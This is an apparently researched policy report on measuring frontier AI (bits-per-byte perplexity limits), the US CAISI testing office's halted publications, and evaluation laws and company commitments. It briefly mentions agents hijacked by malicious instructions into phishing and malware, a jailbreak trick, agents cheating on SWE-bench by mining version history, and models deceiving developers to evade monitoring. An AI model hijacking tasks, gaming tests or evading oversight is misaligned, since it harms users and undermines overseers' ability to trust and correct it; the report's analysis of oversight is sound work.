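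Part of the difference comes from tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder guesses. Log-perplexity averages over tokens, so the score changes even if the model predicts the text equally well. Dividing by bytes, the units in which computers store text, removes this effect:

bits per byte = (log-perplexity ÷ ln 2) × (tokens ÷ bytes)

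Here are two invented models that read the same 1,000 bytes of code:

| | Tokens | Log-perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 0.80 | 0.289 |
| Model B | 200 | 0.95 | 0.274 |

Model A looks better per token, but Model B is the better predictor.

This may already have distorted OpenAI's curve. Zvi mentions a concern that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4's 0.91 would be 0.96 in the new units. GPT-4o's improvement would then be about 0.05 instead of 0.006, and the long flat stretch would start with a drop. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 would be unaffected, because all four came after the change.

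The choice of text also matters. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test as a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code. Pachocki chose this test because OpenAI relies on it most, and he warns that skill at predicting code is a weak indicator of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Code is also repetitive. If OpenAI trains on other parts of its codebase, or on code that its earlier models wrote in the same style, the loss could fall faster than general ability rises.

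The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts it but doesn't rule it out, since OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. A small sample can mislead badly because the gaps between models are small. If the average loss per file had a standard deviation of 0.3, a test on 100 files would have a standard error of 0.03, as large as the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model. Testing both models on the same files cancels much of that error, but two companies that use different files don't get that benefit.

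Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible by running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said was close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If the two models have similar abilities after later training, that would suggest loss is a good common measure, while a large gap would strengthen Kaplan's case. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test a special case and suggested that everyone else use bits per byte and new test sets.

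### Building a version everyone could use

A shared measure would need a common text, with ordinary writing in several languages as well as code, so that no company's habits dominate. The text would have to be large enough to distinguish models whose scores differ by 0.01. Reporting scores in bits per byte would allow comparisons between models with different tokenizers.

The text would also have to stay secret. Otherwise, companies could train on it, and a company near a limit could choose training data or formats that make its model predict the text badly.

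Keeping the text secret is difficult because someone has to run it through the base model on the company's own machines, so the company may have a copy after one use. An evaluator could bring fresh text each time and run several older models on it alongside the new one, much as the ECI links two tests through models evaluated on both. Companies would then have to preserve their old base models. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could run these tests, and according to 机器之心, OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to having them.

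The evaluators would need a rule for when to measure, since a company could stop pretraining just short of the limit, then continue training and call it something else. Pachocki himself says new methods can blur the boundary between training stages. The evaluators could test the model at several points and use the lowest loss. Text-diffusion models would need separate treatment, because they don't produce next-token probabilities in the same way.

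Companies would still have to agree on where to stop. When Pachocki published his proposal, The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to it (*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026). Microsoft and Anthropic have since released figures, but that is much easier than accepting a limit. Altman hopes that discussing perplexity will help companies write the standards they promised under the White House accords. OpenAI's range of 0.68 to 0.70 applies only to its own code and tokens. To translate that range to the shared scale, OpenAI would have to run its models from GPT-3.5 onwards on the shared text and see where the old abilities appeared.

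## The US testing center that stopped publishing

A shared limit on AI development would need an evaluator that rival companies and the public could trust. In the United States, the natural candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office that tests AI models, often before their release. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it in 2025. By November 2026 its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it was still called CAISI during most of the events that follow.

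### What the public used to get

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results from 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other agencies. In software engineering and cybersecurity, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

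The differences were larger in the security tests. In one, testers used malicious instructions to try to divert AI agents from a user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow them than agents based on the leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware inside the simulation. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

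Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". But CAISI warned that the measurements had known limitations and that it wasn't declaring any model superior, as quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. Because the numbers were public, readers could check Lutnick's description against them.

CAISI had improved its method by May 1, 2026, when it evaluated a newer model in a report published by NIST. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* uses item response theory, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, but applies it to single questions instead of whole benchmarks. CAISI gives every question the same slope and sets the scale so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should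 therefore solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement:

| Test | Questions | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91% | 90% | 1 point |
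| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Public | 79% | 74% | 5 points |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Secret | 60% | 44% | 16 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | Mostly secret | 63% | 46% | 17 points |

The gap is much wider on the secret tests, as one would expect if V4 Pro had seen public questions in training. But the gap is also 14 points on a public set of hacking challenges, so leaked questions probably don't explain all of it. Scores on GPQA Diamond are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a gap. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

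CAISI also published what it learned about how to run tests. A research post from NIST describes agents that cheated on SWE-bench Verified by searching a project's version history for information about its later state. Other evaluators could then check their own tests for the same loophole.

### From April to November 2026

Officials have confirmed many of the events that followed, but most of the explanations come from unnamed sources.

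In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job of CAISI director after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, lasted three months. The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation in July and named NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official as saying that Fall's appointment had always been interim.

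On May 5, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security testing before releasing them. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the page with the announcement was gone by May 11, and that neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to questions. A Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cites unnamed people who said White House officials had ordered the deletion while they finished an executive order on AI.

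Trump signed that order on June 2. The same article, again citing unnamed people, reports that the following week National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but she neither confirmed nor denied the halt.

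CAISI still published some evaluations of Chinese models after the halt. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8 but includes a stock market figure from July 17, so it was finished on July 17 or later. On July 23, CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI is supposed to publish evaluations of Chinese models, so officials may have made an exception for them, though this is a guess. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In late November, the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the newest evaluation on the home page of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

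The White House had also become more directly involved in CAISI's work, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on November 8. Two anonymous former officials said in the article that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that the arrangement will let politicians soften or alter test results, while others think it could bring CAISI more attention and money.

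### The secret framework

The June order set up two processes. The first, described in Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), is a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The second is a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before release.

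On August 3, a White House official said the framework was complete but wouldn't describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three unnamed sources who then said the White House had no plans to publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) relays a Politico report that the companies asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference, and that the White House agreed. The companies could therefore help shape rules that applied to them and that nobody else could read.

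Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. It sued to enforce the request on September 1, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Allen argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. This claim goes further than the public evidence, since the framework is voluntary on paper, but a company may find it hard to refuse a government that can restrict its exports.

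The first release, in mid-September, was 132 pages long. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing legible in it except the names of two officials involved. On October 30, the government responded to a narrower request by withholding all 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

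Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports, based on the index of withheld records, that the framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. Twenty-eight of the other records are messages to AI companies about which "trusted partners" may use a covered model before its release. The earliest is from June 25, so the government was clearing partners at least five weeks before it finished the framework.

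In its letter, the government warns that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and invokes an exemption that covers only properly classified information. The June order classified the benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. In August, the White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the administration would broadcast them. An agency can classify a document later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's exemption claim as of early November.

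### Did CAISI's findings affect any decisions?

In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and access to them stopped for a time. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and could test such models, so one might expect its findings to have mattered in these decisions.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that CAISI's tests had little effect on the decision to restrict Anthropic's model. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and several business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department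 to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, citing Politico, gives Fall a larger role in those talks. Together, the accounts suggest that CAISI helped with the technical side of lifting the restrictions but had little say in imposing them.

This evidence is thin because much of it comes from press reports about private meetings. Outsiders also can't judge whether the controls were reasonable, because they can't see CAISI's results. If CAISI found that the models were extremely dangerous, the controls may have been justified even if the advisers never read those results, but if it found little danger, they look arbitrary.

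### Eight times the budget

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer estimates CAISI's 2026 budget at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan, and says AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply that the UK spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year on AISI. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

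Neither body can force a company to cooperate, but AISI publishes far more about American models. In July, it compared open-weight models with the best closed ones on a simulated company network. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did best, followed by Claude Mythos 5. The British government thus published a comparison of two of the most powerful American models a month after the US government reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so this is better evidence of its visibility than of the quality of its work.

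More money wouldn't necessarily restart publication. CAISI wrote its DeepSeek reports on a small budget and reportedly stopped publishing because it was told to. A House bill that went through committee work in June would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer considers the legal status at least as important as the money, because it would make CAISI harder for an administration to sideline.

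AISI doesn't always publish promptly either. In February it calculated that AI's cyber abilities were growing much faster than it had thought, but the public didn't hear about this until April.

### Secrecy and its costs

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. Attackers could use detailed findings to decide which model to steal and what to use it for. The withheld list of trusted partners would show foreign spies which organisations have access to powerful unreleased models, and the list draws on companies' confidential customer records. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* also reports the White House's argument that tests related to national security may contain classified information. The NSA knows how real attacks on protected networks work and can build tests from cases it could never show to a civilian agency.

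Keeping the threshold secret could also stop developers from tuning a model to score just below it, but the June order lets officials share it with developers "as appropriate". The companies with the strongest reason to game the threshold may therefore know it while the public doesn't. The Federation of American Scientists points out another weakness, that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

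Mistakes can go unnoticed when so few people are involved. FrontierMath's faulty answers remained for a year and a half because hardly anyone could see them, and even fewer people will see a classified benchmark. Published results also give companies, researchers and other governments a common record, so they don't have to rely on each developer's own choice of tests.

Publication also makes political interference harder. Near the end of the Biden administration, NIST finished a report on an exercise in which researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. MPost's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) reports that it stayed unpublished under Trump, apparently because it might have conflicted with the new administration's policies. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that secret criteria are "fertile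 ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". But published results can serve political ends too. If a government publishes only evaluations of its rivals' models, the public will get a one-sided picture even if every number is correct.

### Publishing some of it

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that a government can publish findings that warn defenders without teaching anyone how to carry out an attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before the deadline that Moonshot AI, the model's developer, had set for letting anyone download it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the assessment found Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. It never achieved a full exploit, which the leading American models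 managed in 20 of 41 tasks.

More detailed results could follow after a delay. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. After about half a year, many attackers will therefore have a similar ability, and secrecy will protect less. Delaying the summary scores as well would defeat their purpose, because defenders need the warning before attackers catch up.

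The questions can stay secret even if the scores are public, as they did with PortBench. In August, NIST began a broader programme of this kind, in which researchers and developers can test models on hidden data, at first only for image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*).

Outside reviewers with security clearances could read all the classified results and state publicly whether the summary of them is fair. METR did something similar at Anthropic, but readers had to take much of its judgment on trust. They would have to take less on trust with two reviewers who were free to disagree in public. Someone other than the White House would have to choose the reviewers, or they would be open to the same pressure as CAISI's staff.

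CAISI's current mandate covers "unclassified evaluations" and leaves the classified benchmark to the NSA, which suggests how to separate the results to publish from those to withhold. But unclassified results can go unpublished too. A deadline would help. If CAISI had to publish summary scores within, say, 60 days of every major model's release, people would notice a missing report without an unnamed official telling them that publication had stopped.

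## Laws and agreements that require evaluations

No law required CAISI to publish its assessments of American models, so an instruction from the White House was reportedly enough to stop publication. Some laws and voluntary commitments do require testing or reporting. They differ in who must test and when, which outsiders get access, and what the public sees. Most let the company decide what to do after a bad result.

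### Europe's code and three state laws

The EU's AI Act obliges companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to "perform model evaluation" and reduce the risks they find. By default, this duty covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to comply. Its chairs call it "a voluntary tool" in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. A company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act and show compliance another way.

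A signatory to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* carries out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and lighter tests at points it chooses during development. It may go on developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, by criteria it wrote itself. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company can't find a qualified one or shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, according to Kris Yotam's wiki page on the code.

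The second exemption depends partly on benchmark scores, so a saturated test could help a far more capable model qualify as "similarly safe".

The company sends its full report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue.

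California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It places extra duties on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. These developers must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, in the words of the California Legislature. The framework must include the company's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain how the company manages the risks of using its models internally. The law doesn't prescribe a particular test or score.

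The company must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model. The law firm ZwillGen explains that this report covers the results of the company's risk assessments and whether outside evaluators took part. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, and it doesn't have to give any outsider access.

California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much about every ten minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

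New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it mainly requires large developers to "establish and publish safety protocols", and companies must also report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A new state office can write further rules, and the attorney general can sue. The bill first required an outside audit, but lawmakers removed this requirement after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

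Illinois's SB 315, signed in early July, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and the audit requirement on January 1, 2028, and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditor checks only whether a company follows its own standards, so a company with weak standards could pass every year.

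California's law may also miss some highly capable models. It counts a model as a frontier model only if the developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York uses much the same definition. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the best, with fewer operations. A company that has trained at least one larger model must still publish a framework, but the duties attached to each new frontier model may not apply to its smaller models. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review every year whether the law needs updating.

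Congress could override much of this. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi discusses a leaked draft bill in which Anthropic proposed replacing significant parts of state law with federal rules.

### What companies have promised

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the president's preferred name for AI. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, and set up a board committee to oversee both. Each also agreed to have an outside evaluator assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

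Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method. Six companies could therefore all keep the promise and still produce assessments that are not comparable.

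The June executive order on pre-release testing is also voluntary. According to PPC Land, a draft asked for 90 days of access to new models before release, but after industry objections the final order reduced this to at most 30 days.

Companies are more specific in their own safety frameworks. They name dangerous abilities, set thresholds and promise safeguards once a model reaches them, but a company can rewrite its framework as its models approach a threshold. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including the tests that would warn of it, before reaching the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025 without those detailed tests. Anthropic replied that it had openly revised the policy in 2024 and still defined the fourth level's thresholds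 in general terms.

SB 53 makes such changes harder to hide, because it requires a company to publish and explain any material change to its framework within 30 days. But the law covers only what a company puts into the framework it files. Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use, and that the latest version of Anthropic's main policy drops its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally. If he is right about the compliance framework, California may have little to enforce while a model remains inside the company.

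Anthropic's newest promise addresses that period. In September, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access," as quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six evaluators have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions.

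OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo may publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee said that a team had skipped a safety test and Apollo found no other evidence, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

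| Instrument | Who tests | Before internal use? | Outsiders with access | What the public gets | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Company and outside evaluators | Lighter tests during development | Evaluators | Summaries, where needed | Company must make the risk acceptable before it proceeds |
| California SB 53 | Company | Depends on its framework | None required | Framework; report at release | Depends on its framework |
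| New York RAISE Act (2027) | Company | Depends on its framework | None required | Framework; report at release | Depends on its framework |
| Illinois SB 315 (2027) | Company | Depends on its framework | Compliance auditor, from 2028 | Framework | Depends on its framework |
| White House Accord | Company and outside evaluator | Monitoring during training | Evaluator | Nothing required | Company fixes the problem |
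| Anthropic's agreement with METR | METR assesses risk alongside Anthropic's own tests | Access is continuous | METR | METR's findings, with redactions | Nothing specified |

### An unreleased model crosses a threshold

Suppose a large Californian company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. On December 15, 2026, tests show that the model has crossed the company's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. Staff start using the model the next day, and the company has no plans to release it.

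Under the EU AI Act, a company has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations. If the Act applies to the model, the Commission learns that it exists but not what the tests found. The full risk report isn't due until the model goes on the market, and the company may never release it.

California's 15-day deadline covers only "critical safety incidents", such as a catastrophe that has already caused harm, so it doesn't apply to a high test score either. But the company does have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or at another reasonable interval, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. If the company sent its last summary on December 1, the next would be due around March 1, eleven weeks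 after the test. At METR's latest doubling time, the best models' time horizons would grow by about 60% in those weeks.

The office receives the summary through a confidential channel, and the law exempts the summary from public records requests. If the company had used only 8 × 10²⁵ operations, it might not have to send one.

New York's and Illinois's laws take effect about two weeks after the test. Their 72-hour deadlines also apply to incidents, not to test results. An Illinois auditor could check in 2028 whether the company had followed its own procedures. The federal review comes before a release, so without one it would never start. Under the White House Accord, the company's board committee should hear about the result, but the accord sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to tell the public.

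Embedded evaluators would probably learn of the result first, perhaps within days, but they would still need time to investigate, write up their findings and negotiate redactions. At Anthropic, METR reported on November 5 that models from July had plausibly crossed such a threshold.

So no rule guarantees that the public will learn of the model while it stays inside the company. A company may disclose such a model voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it mentioned an unreleased model in its August risk report.

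California counts it as a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer during ordinary work to get around its monitoring, and this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company then has 15 days to report the incident. The public would see only anonymised, combined information in the state's yearly report, which starts in 2027.

### Proposals to close the gap

The simplest reform would be to treat a crossed threshold like an incident, requiring the company to tell the government by a short deadline and publish a brief notice. The notice could name the threshold without revealing how the company trained the model. But companies set their own thresholds, and one that wanted to avoid publicity could set them higher or test less often. An independent reviewer would also have to check the thresholds and the testing schedule.

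METR wants regular outside assessments that don't depend on a release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and recommends periodic assessment of internal use throughout the industry. In October METR added terms for such work. The plan, which METR lists on its website, aims to tell the public more about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. According to NDTV's summary, developers should allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. In the earlier example of the skipped safety test, a private interview would let the employee speak without a manager listening, but it would help only if the evaluator could also publish what she said.

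Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and that evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. They propose a common way to describe levels of access. Readers could then tell whether an independent team had questioned a chatbot for a week or examined the training data for three months.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor who certified such a score would add authority to a number that means little. Cotra wants companies to publish the underlying evidence first, so that many researchers can work out which standards make sense. Her argument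 is persuasive for loss of control, but weaker for checks on plain facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised.

### Cost, secrets and outdated tests

Trade groups opposed the Illinois bill over liability, unclear standards and its effect on open-source work, according to Particle News. Cost is a weak objection for the companies these laws cover. METR's study of Anthropic took about half a person-year. Even at $1 million per person-year, that would cost about $500,000, or 0.1% of the revenue of a company just above California's $500 million threshold.

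Qualified people are harder to find. Four such studies a year at each of five companies would occupy eleven or twelve specialists full time, and each study covers only one kind of risk. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has raised about $71 million but has struggled to hire enough researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues that six people can't audit a frontier company and that much will go unreviewed, though he still prefers the arrangement to having nobody there.

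Companies also worry about trade secrets. Anthropic withholds model architecture partly because its evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This fear is reasonable, since METR now works inside OpenAI too. To protect its secrets, Anthropic keeps the METR team's work hidden even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Companies could also report confidentially to a regulator, but California's summaries show that the public then learns nothing.

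In July 2025 Anthropic warned against writing tests into law because evaluation methods "become outdated within months", as quoted in SD Times' *Anthropic proposes transparency framework for frontier AI development*. The record supports this warning. For example, a law that named FrontierMath would now rely on a saturated test. The laws covered here set duties but let others choose the tests. They do specify an amount of training compute, which has become outdated as Anthropic feared tests would.

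### Evaluators who need permission

Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He adds that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, because its staff have close social ties to AI companies and share a research centre with some of those companies' employees. As an example of such ties, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board. Rules like those for accountants would at least bar her from working on METR's assessments of OpenAI.

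Under Anthropic's standard, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it can't do this work without Anthropic's permission. So far that dependence hasn't stopped METR from publishing the unwelcome finding that Anthropic may have crossed its own threshold. METR might be more cautious if a company threatened to end its access.

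Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Illinois will require audits, but developers will choose and hire their own auditors, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

The EU comes closest to the banking model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission has already hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). An evaluator appointed by the Commission would have a legal right of access that METR lacks at Anthropic, at least for models the Act covers.
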